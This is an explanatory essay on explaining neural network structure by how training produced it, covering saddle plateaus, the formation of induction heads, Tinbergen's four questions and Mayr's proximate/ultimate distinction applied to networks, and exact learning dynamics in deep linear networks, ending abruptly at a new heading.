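# Explaining the structure of neural networks by how they were trained

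## Background: networks, gradient descent and circuits

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets these weights. One way to explain a trained network is to work out what its parts now compute. Another is to describe how training produced those parts, in what order and under what conditions. The second is called a developmental explanation, and philosophers also call it etiological.

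In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained two characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The network had to give that character's label. Labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network couldn't simply memorize them. Accuracy first settled at about 50%, because the network had narrowed five possible labels down to the two in the sequence and put roughly equal weight on each. Then the loss, the measure of error, suddenly fell to almost nothing, and accuracy reached 99.99%. The drop coincided with the formation of an induction circuit, a specific arrangement of components inside the network.

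The explanation below of what the circuit does is fairly complete. It is not obvious from the finished weights why the circuit formed at that point in training and not much earlier. This is a different type of question, much as the biologist Niko Tinbergen held that how an animal's behaviour works and how it develops are separate questions.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

The simplest network of interest has two layers of weights. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. The output is a weighted sum of the results:

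$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{H} v_i\,\sigma(w_i \cdot x)$$

Here $w_i$ and $v_i$ are the first- and second-layer weights of neuron $i$, $H$ is the number of neurons and $\sigma$ is the activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, write other kinds of layer as the same sort of sum over what they call "units". A unit can be a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that slides across an image) or an attention head.

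Without the activation function, the layers are equivalent to one linear map, because multiplying by one matrix and then another is the same as multiplying by their product. Theorists still study these deep linear networks because their training is simple enough to solve but complicated enough to be interesting, since the output is linear in the input but nonlinear in the weights.

The usual loss in this theory is squared error: the squared difference between the network's output and the correct output, averaged over the training data. (Language models use cross-entropy instead, which penalises a low probability on the correct answer. An even bet between two labels costs $\log 2$, and that is where the loss sat in the experiment above.) Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and each step moves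 the weights a little way downhill:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together and $\eta$ is the learning rate. As $\eta$ shrinks towards zero, the steps merge into a continuous path that obeys a differential equation, $d\theta/dt = -\nabla L(\theta)$. This is gradient flow. Most of the exact results concern gradient flow, since a differential equation is much easier to solve than a long chain of discrete steps. Practical training takes finite steps, estimates the gradient from random batches of data and often uses a modified update rule, so a theorem about gradient flow still needs checking against real runs.

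Training also needs a starting point, normally a set of random weights. Their scale matters a great deal. Much of the theory assumes small initialisation, where all weights start close to zero.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues list these ingredients (architecture, data, loss, update rule and initialisation) and point out that all of them can be observed directly. An experimenter can record every weight and loss value at every step. In their view, a theory is hard to develop because the ingredients interact in complex ways, not because researchers lack access to them.

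### Modes and rank

For a linear network trained on squared error, the data matter only through a few averages. The important one here is the matrix of input-output correlations, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the average of output $i$ times input $j$. Suppose there are two inputs and two outputs, and the matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first output varies strongly with the sum of the inputs, and the second varies more weakly with their difference. The singular value decomposition finds pairings like these in any matrix by splitting it into modes, each of which pairs one input direction with one output direction. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The strength of a mode, called its singular value, is the factor by which the matrix stretches a vector along the mode's input direction.

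In the example, $M$ turns the input $(1,1)$ into $(6,0)$ and the input $(1,-1)$ into $(0,2)$. Both inputs have length $\sqrt{2}$, so the singular values are $6/\sqrt{2} \approx 4.2$ and $2/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$. The matrix is the sum of its two modes:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

(These numbers are rigged so that each mode occupies one row. In general a mode mixes all the inputs and all the outputs.)

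The rank of a matrix is the number of modes with a singular value above zero. $M$ has rank two, and each of the two pieces has rank one. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, $M$ is the linear map that fits the data best. A network that had learned only the stronger mode so far would then compute the first piece, getting the first output right and returning zero for the second. So we can check whether the network's rank grows during training by decomposing the product of its weight matrices at different times.

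### Saddles and plateaus

Gradient flow stops wherever the gradient is zero. Such a point may be a minimum, where no small move lowers the loss, or a saddle, where the loss can still fall in some direction.

Two weights in a row are enough to produce a saddle. Let the network compute $abx$, let the correct output be $x$ itself, and let the inputs have unit variance. With a conventional factor of one half, the loss is

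$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - ab)^2$$

The slopes are $-b(1-ab)$ for $a$ and $-a(1-ab)$ for $b$. At $a = b = 0$ both are zero, although the loss there is 0.5 and a perfect solution exists. From there, raising both weights together lowers the loss, while raising one and lowering the other increases it.

Near this saddle the slopes are about as small as the weights, so the weights barely move. If both start at 0.0001, they grow exponentially but take 6.9 units of time to reach 0.1. By then they have grown a thousandfold, but the loss has only fallen from 0.500 to 0.490. Over the next 3 units it falls below 0.02. A graph of the loss therefore shows a plateau, a stretch in which the loss hardly changes, followed by a drop. The weights grow at a nearly constant percentage rate throughout the plateau, which ends when they are large enough to affect the loss noticeably, without any abrupt change in the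 weights themselves.

Each tenfold reduction in the starting weights adds about 2.3 units to the wait, and weights that start at exactly zero never leave. More generally, according to *Revisiting Normalized Gradient Descent* (2017), gradient descent converges to a saddle only from a negligible set of starting points, but it can stay near one for any length of time. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (2017) constructs functions on which the delay is exponentially long, though its simplest examples need starting points that nobody would choose in practice. Depth makes the wait longer because, with three small weights in a row, each slope contains a product of two small numbers instead of just one small number. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, describe the same effect in networks with activation functions,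 where small starting weights put the output near zero and the layers' small weights then weaken the gradient further.

A plateau in the loss curve doesn't prove that there is a saddle nearby in the loss landscape. Singh and colleagues write only that their plateau "may be indicative" of one.

A network can keep changing while its loss is flat. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence and give the remainder after dividing each sum by 17. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but the share of the network's attention that went to the relevant numbers rose noticeably. The researchers could read the attention pattern by eye only after the loss dropped.

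### Transformers and circuits

A transformer processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a long vector called the residual stream, which begins as a numerical code for that token. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because all the layers exchange information through it and it does no processing itself.

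Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors at that position and all earlier ones. The better a key matches the query, the more attention the head gives to that key's position. The head then mixes what it reads from these positions, weighted by attention, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Separate sets of weights determine where a head attends and what it copies. The heads in a layer work independently, and their outputs are added together. Full transformers also have layers of ordinary hidden neurons between the attention layers, but many of the small models in this literature leave them out.

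A circuit is a set of components and connections that carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers' standard test of a proposed circuit is ablation, in which they switch a component off, for instance by setting its output to zero, and measure what gets worse. A component is necessary if the behaviour suffers without it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives with everything else switched off. Real circuits rarely pass both tests cleanly. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

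Switching off a head can understate its importance, partly because of redundancy. Singh and colleagues studied a network with eight heads in its second layer. Switching off the strongest head left accuracy at around 98%, and so did switching off the other seven instead. Either the strongest head alone or the other seven together could do nearly the whole job.

Ablation describes a network at one point in training. To follow a circuit over time, researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from different points in training, and repeat the measurement on each. When Singh and colleagues cut the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output, the finished network lost 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, but at earlier checkpoints those heads had helped lower the loss.

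### How an induction circuit works

When a sequence contains token A followed by token B, and later A again, an induction circuit predicts that the pattern will repeat and B will come next. It uses two attention heads in different layers.

The first is a previous-token head, in an earlier layer. At every position, it attends one step back and writes the identity of the preceding token into the current position's residual stream. The residual stream at B therefore contains the information that the preceding token was A.

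The induction head is in a later layer. At the final A, it forms a query from the current token. Its keys come from the records that the previous-token head wrote, so the query matches the position whose preceding token was A, which is the position of B. Matching on the tokens themselves would have led back to the first A, which doesn't help predict what follows. The head copies the identity of B to the final position, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

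Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, because the later head needs the earlier one's output. The wiring is harder to trace in larger networks, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and raise the score of the token it attends to. Because the tokens are random, the head can't rely on familiar phrases.

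### In-context and in-weights learning

The induction rule works for any tokens A and B. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, describe this in terms of relabelling. If every token is consistently swapped for another, the same mechanism still gives the right answer. This makes induction a case of in-context learning, in which a network uses information in its input to solve a task without changing its weights. In-weights learning means answering from associations that training has stored in the weights, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack". *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) makes the same distinction. Olsson and colleagues measure in-context learning more broadly, by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th.

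Often either in-context or in-weights learning would give the right answer, so experimenters need inputs that separate them. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) used two tests to do this, on networks trained on images whose labels never changed. In the in-context test, each sequence showed four examples from each of two new image classes, with newly assigned labels, and then asked for the label of another image from one of those classes, which the network could get only from the context. In the in-weights test, the images in a sequence all came from different classes and kept their training labels, so the context did not contain the answer and the network had to rely on its weights.

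The two sources can also conflict. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) gives a language model the sentence "Cxx1h lives in Kjheergg" and asks where Cxx1h lives. The original model copied Kjheergg from the prompt. After further training, the model answered Kxxh, a city that was not in the prompt. But when asked about Vzbiik, another invented name, the retrained model still copied the city from the prompt.

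## Four questions to ask about a trained network

In 1963 Tinbergen listed four questions a biologist can ask about a behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, what function it serves, and how it evolved. Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024), in *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, answer all four for a bird that flaps its wings to help it run up a steep surface. The mechanism is that the bird grips with its feet while its wingbeats push it against the slope. Chicks start flapping early and develop more force as their feathers grow. The behaviour's function is to help the bird escape predators with much less energy than taking off would take. Cuskley and colleagues trace its evolution to dinosaurs that did not yet fly, whose feathers had at first kept them warm.

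None of these answers replaces another. A biologist could know every step of the chick's development without knowing how the wingbeats hold the bird to the slope. A part's present use can also differ from its original one, as it does for the feathers.

Two years before Tinbergen, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr divided causes in biology into two kinds. *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (Laland, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) explains the division with Mayr's own example, bird migration. A proximate cause acts immediately, as when day length changes the concentration of a hormone in a bird's brain. An ultimate cause is historical. Birds migrate because natural selection favoured ancestors that did. Mayr thought biologists often quarrelled over "the cause" of something when one side meant a proximate cause and the other an ultimate one.

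Nesse (2019), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, fits the two schemes together, with Mayr's distinction as the rows of a table:

| | One form, at one time | A sequence over time |
|---|---|---|
| **Proximate** | Mechanism: what is the structure of the trait? | Development: how does the trait develop in individuals? |
| **Evolutionary** | Function: how have variations in the trait influenced fitness? | Evolution: what is the trait's evolutionary history? |

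Development counts as proximate because it takes place within one life, even though it is a history. A circuit account and a developmental explanation of the same network therefore both belong in the top row. The fit is imperfect, however. Conley (2020) argues in *Mayr and Tinbergen* that Mayr's text doesn't support such a clean mapping, and that Mayr aimed to show that evolutionary biology can't be reduced to physics or to other parts of biology.

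In a recording for Web of Stories, Mayr said that living things always have both kinds of cause and that inanimate matter has only one. A neural network doesn't fit that rule neatly, because it isn't alive but all four questions seem to have answers for it.

### One induction head, four answers

Take the strongest induction head in the network that Singh and colleagues trained on handwritten characters. Its mechanism is the matching and copying described earlier. Its development ran from random weights through a plateau to a sudden drop in the loss as the circuit formed. (That is only a description. A developmental explanation would also say why the circuit formed then.)

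The head's obvious function is to supply the correct label, but saying what something is "good for" requires a standard. For the bird, the standard is survival and reproduction. For the head, it could be the training loss, the experimenters' purposes or the needs of some later user. These coincide on a task this small but may differ in a commercial language model.

The question of evolution is the hardest of the four to answer, because this head formed from scratch in one training run and had no ancestors. The transformer design that made it possible does have a history. Researchers first built transformers for machine translation, and others copied the design because it worked well on many other tasks. That history explains why the network has attention heads in two layers, but not why this particular head does induction.

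### How the scheme has been carried over to machines

In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) proposed studying AI systems much as biologists study animals, using Tinbergen's questions. Machines have mechanisms, they write, and develop as information from the environment shapes their behaviour. A machine's behaviour has consequences that make some machines more common than others. Past environments and human decisions also continue to influence that behaviour, which is the machine's counterpart to evolutionary history. Mechanism, in their sense, includes more than the algorithm. For example, how a driverless car changes lanes depends on its driving policy, the resolution of its sensors, and the responsiveness of its brakes and steering.

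In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), He, Achterberg and colleagues apply the four questions to interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks. They assign the question of mechanism to researchers who trace circuits. Development covers training data, supervised learning, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and architecture. Evolution covers market forces and other pressures that affect which kinds of model become dominant. Function covers the purpose a machine serves and why some features of models prevail over others.

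This division is sensible for whole systems but less clear at the scale of a circuit. An architecture is normally fixed before training starts, so it resembles something inherited more than something acquired. He and colleagues also treat work that explains a language model's behaviour by its training on next-word prediction as an evolutionary style of explanation. For example, to explain how a model solves a simple cipher, researchers using this approach look at which tokens were probable in the training data before they look for a deciphering circuit. The same training process is therefore treated as both development and something like an evolutionary past.

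Cuskley and colleagues use the four questions to argue that language models tell us little about how humans acquire language. They consider the questions much closer to settled for the models, because people designed the models recently, and they describe the models' development as more linear than a child's. The comparison with children may well hold. But people did not design the induction head, which formed under the training procedure they designed, and a network that plateaus and then improves suddenly did not develop linearly in any ordinary sense.

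### Is training more like evolution or development?

The researcher Naomi Saphra has likened training to evolution. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) likens studying a finished network to anatomy and studying its training to embryology.

An example from the philosopher Elliott Sober's *The Nature of Selection* (1984) helps separate them. Suppose every child in a classroom can read at a certain level because the school admitted only children who could. The admission test explains why the room contains good readers. It doesn't explain why any particular child can read, which depends on how that child learned. Natural selection works like the admission test. A population changes because some members leave more descendants, even if no individual changes.

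Gradient descent changes a single network, as lessons change a student. At each step, it calculates which small change to the weights would lower the loss and makes that change. It doesn't produce variant networks and copy the best performers, though some other training methods do. Researchers often add selection, like an admission test, when they train the same network several times, for example with twenty different settings, and publish the best result. This selection explains why the published network is good, but its weights still need a developmental explanation, an account of how training changed them.

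Evolution and gradient descent do share some mathematics. Take the two-weight network from the background section, which computes $abx$ and should output $x$, and start both weights at the same small positive value. Gradient flow then gives $da/dt = a(1-a^2)$, and the product $s = ab$ follows

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2s(1-s)$$

This is the logistic equation. With a different constant, it also describes the share of a population that carries a favourable gene in the simplest models of selection. A rare gene spreads exponentially at first, but goes unnoticed because so few individuals carry it. It then takes over quickly and levels off. A gene that nobody carries can't spread, just as weights at exactly zero never grow.

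In both processes, growth is proportional to what is already there, which is a closer resemblance than the loose idea that both improve something. The difference is that the population gains more copies, while a single quantity gets larger in the network.

### What could count as a lineage

Evolution needs a line of descent, and there are several candidates. One is the descent of architectures, since designers copy a design, alter it and pass it on. Cuskley and colleagues speak of a "cultural phylogeny" of transformers. This kind of descent passes on the design but not the learned structure, so each new network trained from random weights has to form its induction heads again.

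A family of models, such as successive versions a company releases, is a looser case. One version may share code, data, staff and sometimes weights with the last, but what carries over varies and is often secret.

Fine-tuning comes closest to biological inheritance because it involves copying, variation and selection. It starts from a copy of an existing network's weights, with induction heads already formed, and trains that copy further on new data. One original can have thousands of descendants, and people copy some originals far more than others because of what they can do. Unlike an animal, though, the retrained model in the background section, which answered that Cxx1h lives in Kxxh, could count as either an older stage of the original or its offspring, and the weights alone don't settle which. "Offspring" seems natural if the original still exists, but if the experimenters had overwritten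 it, it would seem natural to call the retrained model the same network at a later stage.

None of this matters much for the small networks in most of the theory, because each is trained once from random weights and no later network is derived from it.

### Does a low loss give a part a function?

The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Etiological theories of function explain the difference by history, since hearts exist because they pump blood, not because they make noise. In Larry Wright's 1973 version, a part has the function of doing something if the part is there because it does that thing, and if doing it is a result of the part's being there.

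An induction head seems to exist partly because of what it does. When it was still weak, it moved the output slightly towards the correct label. This lowered the loss, so gradient descent strengthened the head.

The final loss alone can't establish whether a part of the network has a function, because it is a single number for the whole network. A network with a very low loss may contain weights that have hardly moved from their random starting values, and parts whose effects cancel out. To say that a part has a function, we need to know that its own effect on the loss produced the gradients that built it. A part's function can also change during training. If the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output had a function early in the training that Singh and colleagues followed, it had largely lost that function by the end.

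Wright's conditions also count too many effects as functions. If a ReLU neuron in a two-layer network has a negative weighted sum for every training example, its output is always zero, so the gradient on its weights is also zero and it never recovers. The neuron's inactivity persists because it blocks the gradient, and blocking the gradient is a result of the inactivity. Wright's conditions therefore imply, absurdly, that the function of the inactivity is to block the gradient. Christopher Boorse made the same kind of objection in 1976, using the example of a leaking gas hose that knocks out anyone who might have repaired it.

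Ruth Millikan's theory, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), avoids this by requiring ancestry. In the basic case, a part has the function of doing something if it descends by copying from earlier parts that did it, and exists because they did. A dead neuron has no such ancestors. A newly formed induction head has none either, but Millikan also allows a new thing to derive its function from the mechanism that produced it. A chameleon may turn a pattern that no chameleon has shown before, and the pattern still has the function of camouflage, because the mechanism that produced it was selected for matching the skin to the background. Training code fits this description fairly well, since programmers have copied it from project to project because it produces networks that predict well. The parts it builds could therefore inherit a function from it.

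Another possibility is to look for a population inside the network. Justin Garson's generalized theory of function (2017) drops the requirement of reproduction. It requires only that some members of a population persist at the expense of others because of what they do, as may happen with connections between brain cells. The units of a network can compete in roughly this way, since they all respond to the same remaining error. Suppose two paths share the job of the two-weight network, so that the output is $(a_1b_1 + a_2b_2)x$. If both weights in the first path start at 0.01 and both in the second at 0.001, all four grow by the same factor until the error is gone. The first path then contributes 99% of the output and the second 1%.

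But the first path's only advantage was a head start. This is like genetic drift, in which chance decides which variants spread. The competition resembles selection only when units grow at different rates because they compute different things. Garson's approach is therefore promising for some parts of some networks, but each case has to be checked. Under all of these theories, a low loss alone is not enough to establish a part's function.

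### The dispute over Mayr, and feedback in training

Laland and colleagues accept Mayr's point that proximate and ultimate explanations are not rivals, but they object to treating development as purely proximate and therefore irrelevant to explaining evolution. This treatment seems harmless for bird migration, because the seasons don't change in response to the birds. But the peacock's tail evolved because peahens preferred it, and the preference evolved along with the tail. Peahens' choices, shaped partly by their experience growing up, are proximate causes of mating and also a source of selection on males. Similarly, earthworms change the soil they live in, and the changed soil then exerts selection on earthworms. Laland and colleagues call this reciprocal causation and think it may be the normal case. They think Tinbergen's four questions don't remove the difficulty, because the answers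 still depend on one another and cultural evolution can be classed as either development or evolution.

Dickins and Barton (2013), in *Reciprocal causation and the proximate–ultimate distinction*, reply that Laland and colleagues rely on the distinction they attack, and that biologists could already account for the cases they describe. Gardner (2013), in *Ultimate explanations concern the adaptive rationale for organism design*, limits ultimate explanations to the adaptive reason for a trait. He argues that if they covered every process in the trait's past, random drift would count as an ultimate explanation, and ultimate explanations would no longer be distinct from proximate ones. Conley argues that Mayr never meant to exclude proximate causes from evolutionary explanations. Much of this is a disagreement over what "ultimate" should mean, but under any definition the peacock remains a problem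 for anyone who treats the source of selection as fixed.

Training has a feedback loop too. In the two-weight network, the slope for $a$ depends on $b$. When $a$ is zero, the slope is −0.01 if $b$ is 0.01 and −1 if $b$ is 1. The same small increase in $a$ lowers the loss a hundred times as much in the second case, even though the data and the correct answer are the same. Similarly, an induction head's matching step depends on the records of a previous-token head, so how strongly training pushes it to match depends on how far that other head has developed. Saying that the induction head formed because it lowers the loss is therefore incomplete, since whether it does depends on the rest of the network at the time.

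This is more like the peacock and peahen example than the migration example, but the dispute over Mayr doesn't arise here. Biologists disagree about how the timescale of an individual's life relates to that of successive generations, whereas a single training run has only one timescale. Its differential equation already includes the feedback, so nobody has to decide whether to include development in a separate account of evolution.

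The environment usually stays fixed as well, since the training examples don't change in response to the network. They do in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from the results of its own actions and so partly creates its own data, much as an earthworm changes the soil it lives in. When developers train a new model on text that an older one wrote, there are again two timescales, and explaining the network's structure involves much the same problem that biologists face.

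### Triggering and structuring causes

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes, a distinction that doesn't require populations or generations. When a room gets cold and the thermostat switches on the heating, the fall in temperature is the triggering cause. The fall switches on the heating rather than the lights because an electrician wired the thermostat that way, and this wiring is the structuring cause.

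For a network, the input is the trigger and training is the main structuring cause. In the Cxx1h example, the original model and the retrained one received the same input, so only a difference in structure can explain their different answers. A circuit account describes that structure, while a developmental explanation describes how it came about.

Dretske argued that learning can give an internal state control over an animal's movements because of what that state indicates about the world, and that this happens during the animal's lifetime. His account suits a network better than a theory that requires ancestors, but it leaves open whether a network's parts indicate anything in his sense.

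Dretske's terms don't separate development from evolution, because the choice of architecture is a structuring cause just as much as training is. What counts as structure also depends on the timescale. In in-context learning, the examples early in a prompt determine what the last token will trigger, although the weights stay the same. He et al. mention in-context learning as a possible example of development over a machine's "lifetime". In what follows, development means change in the weights.

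### Where the theories of training belong

The mathematical theories of training answer the question about development. They derive how the weights change, given the architecture, data, loss and starting weights. They don't explain why engineers use that architecture or loss, which is a question about evolution in the broad sense used by Rahwan and colleagues.

Theories of training address the other two questions, mechanism and function, less directly. A theory that gives all the weights at every moment also gives the final ones, but explaining the mechanism still requires working out what those weights compute, which is easy for two weights and hard for a transformer. Function is involved through the gradient, because how fast a part grows depends on how much its growth would lower the loss. The equation for $s$ can be read as the development of a product of two weights or as the reward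 for getting the answer right.

A theory of training is worth having if it explains things that the finished weights leave open, such as why one part formed before another, how much time passed between them, and what would have happened from a different start. In deep linear networks, these questions have exact answers. Training helped cause the weights, but that alone is a weak reason to study it, because the computer chips helped cause them too. In *The Proximate–Ultimate Distinction and Evolutionary Developmental biology*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, Massimo Pigliucci draws on work with Raphael Scholl to make the same general point against one argument for bringing development into evolutionary biology. He writes that if causal completeness were the reason, biologists might equally demand a synthesis of evolution with biochemistry.

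## Exact solutions for deep linear networks

The two-weight network in the background section had only one thing to learn, but a network with many inputs and outputs has several, and learning one can interfere with learning another. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found starting weights that prevent this interference. With these weights, the network behaves like a set of separate two-weight networks, one for each mode of the data, and a short formula gives the time it takes to learn each mode.

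### From weight matrices to modes

The network has one hidden layer and no activation function. The matrix $W_1$ leads from the inputs to the hidden neurons and $W_2$ from the hidden neurons to the outputs, so the output is $W_2W_1x$. With squared error, gradient flow becomes

$$\tau\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^\top\left(\Sigma^{yx} - W_2W_1\Sigma^{xx}\right), \qquad \tau\frac{dW_2}{dt} = \left(\Sigma^{yx} - W_2W_1\Sigma^{xx}\right)W_1^\top$$

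Here $\Sigma^{yx}$ is the matrix of input-output correlations and $\Sigma^{xx}$ is the matrix of correlations among the inputs. Both are sums over the training examples rather than the averages used in the background section, but this changes only the unit of time. $\tau$ is one divided by the learning rate, and $\top$ swaps a matrix's rows and columns.

The bracket contains the correlations that the network doesn't yet reproduce. Each layer changes by this remaining error multiplied by the other layer's weights, which is the same feedback as between $a$ and $b$ in the two-weight network. The equations are hard to solve directly because they contain products of three weight matrices.

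The first simplification is to assume whitened inputs, meaning that $\Sigma^{xx}$ is the identity matrix. The inputs are then uncorrelated and have equal variance, and training depends on the data only through $\Sigma^{yx}$.

The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes, $\Sigma^{yx} = USV^\top$. The columns of $V$ are the input directions, the columns of $U$ are the output directions, and $S$ has the singular values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Saxe and colleagues then measure the weights along these directions instead of along the individual inputs and outputs, by writing $W_1 = \overline{W}_1V^\top$ and $W_2 = U\overline{W}_2$. The equations become

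$$\tau\frac{d\overline{W}_1}{dt} = \overline{W}_2^\top\left(S - \overline{W}_2\overline{W}_1\right), \qquad \tau\frac{d\overline{W}_2}{dt} = \left(S - \overline{W}_2\overline{W}_1\right)\overline{W}_1^\top$$

This rotates the coordinates without changing the network. The target is now diagonal, so each input direction should drive only its own output direction.

For mode $\alpha$, let $a_\alpha$ be the vector of weights from its input direction to the hidden neurons, and $b_\alpha$ the vector of weights from the hidden neurons to its output direction. The dot product $a_\alpha\cdot b_\alpha$ is the strength of mode $\alpha$ in the network so far. For a different mode $\gamma$, the product $a_\alpha\cdot b_\gamma$ is the strength of an unwanted link, from the input direction of one mode to the output direction of another. In these terms,

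$$\tau\frac{da_\alpha}{dt} = (s_\alpha - a_\alpha\cdot b_\alpha)\,b_\alpha \;-\; \sum_{\gamma\neq\alpha}(a_\alpha\cdot b_\gamma)\,b_\gamma$$

and $b_\alpha$ obeys the same equation with the letters exchanged.

As long as the mode is weaker in the network than in the data, the part before the minus sign pulls $a_\alpha$ towards $b_\alpha$ and lengthens it. The equation for $b_\alpha$ likewise pulls $b_\alpha$ towards $a_\alpha$, so the two vectors grow and line up. Saxe and colleagues call this cooperation. The sum after the minus sign produces competition, which weakens the unwanted links by pushing the weights of different modes towards orthogonal directions in the hidden layer. Competition also makes the equations hard to solve, because it ties the equation for each mode to all the others.

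### A start without competition

The competition is exactly zero if each mode has its own direction $r_\alpha$ in the hidden layer, at right angles to the other modes' directions, and $a_\alpha$ and $b_\alpha$ both start as multiples of $r_\alpha$. Every unwanted link then has strength zero. Each of the two vectors changes only along the other, and both lie along $r_\alpha$, so neither turns and the unwanted links stay at zero throughout training. Such weight settings form an invariant manifold, meaning that gradient flow that starts on it never leaves.

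Only the lengths of the two vectors can now change. Dropping the subscripts, we have

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab)$$

This is the two-weight network again, with the target $s$ in place of 1. Multiplying the left equation by $a$ and the right one by $b$ makes their right-hand sides identical. So $a^2$ and $b^2$ grow at the same rate, and $a^2 - b^2$ keeps its starting value. This conservation comes from a symmetry, since doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves the output unchanged.

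If both weights start close to zero, $a^2 - b^2$ starts close to zero and remains there, so it is reasonable to set $a = b$. The strength of the mode, $u = ab$, then obeys

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u)$$

which has the solution

$$u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/u_0}$$

where $u_0$ is the starting strength. The curve is a sigmoid: flat at first, then steep, then flat again at $s$. The time it takes to get from $u_0$ to some later strength $u_f$ is

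$$t = \frac{\tau}{2s}\left[\ln\frac{u_f}{s-u_f} - \ln\frac{u_0}{s-u_0}\right]$$

A mode takes a time of about $(\tau/s)\ln(s/\epsilon)$ to grow from a small strength $\epsilon$ to within $\epsilon$ of its target. The logarithm changes slowly with $s$, so the learning time is of order $\tau/s$, and a mode twice as strong takes roughly half as long to learn.

### A canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose

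These four items come from a later paper, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), which applies the solution to the growth of children's knowledge. A version with seven properties is small enough to solve by hand. All four items grow, the two animals move, and the two plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The network receives one item at a time as a one-hot input, with a 1 in that item's place and 0 elsewhere, and has to output that item's properties. These inputs are already white if each item appears equally often.

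The modes follow from how many properties the items share. Each item has three properties, shares two with the other member of its group, and shares one (growing) with each item in the other group. In the order canary, salmon, oak, rose, this gives

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 3&2&1&1\\2&3&1&1\\1&1&3&2\\1&1&2&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $K$ by $(1,1,1,1)$ gives the same vector times 7. For $(1,1,-1,-1)$ the factor is 3, and for $(1,-1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,-1)$ it is 1. These factors are the squares of the singular values. With $\tau = 1$ and a starting strength of 0.001 for every mode, the formula gives the following times.

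| Mode | Input direction | Singular value | Time to half strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four have in common | $(1,1,1,1)$ | $\sqrt7 \approx 2.65$ | 1.49 |
| Animals against plants | $(1,1,-1,-1)$ | $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$ | 2.15 |
| Canary against salmon | $(1,-1,0,0)$ | 1 | 3.45 |
| Oak against rose | $(0,0,1,-1)$ | 1 | 3.45 |

The network learns to tell plants from animals before it can tell two plants or two animals apart. At time 2.15, when the split between the groups is half complete, the splits within them are at 7% of their final strength.

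A network that had learned only the strongest mode would output the average over all four items, whichever item it was given: 1 for growing, 0.5 for moving, 0.5 for having roots and 0.25 for each private property. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) examines this earliest stage in linear networks with bias terms, in convolutional networks and in people. Adding the next mode corrects the outputs for moving and having roots for every item, but the canary and the salmon still get identical outputs, with 0.5 for flying and 0.5 for swimming.

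The network temporarily predicts, to some degree, that salmon fly, although nothing in the data suggests this. Using the formula for all the modes together, its output for "salmon" and "flies" rises from near zero to a peak of about 0.38 at time 2.6, then falls back to zero as the network separates the two animals. The error on this property grows for a while because the quickest way to reduce the total error is to treat all animals alike.

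The stages become more distinct as the starting weights shrink. With a starting strength of one millionth, the half-strength times are 2.79, 4.15 and 6.91, and the gaps between them are about twice as long as before. Each mode still takes exactly as long to climb from 10% to 90% of its final strength. Between the climbs, the loss is nearly flat because the network is passing close to a saddle.

### What depth changes

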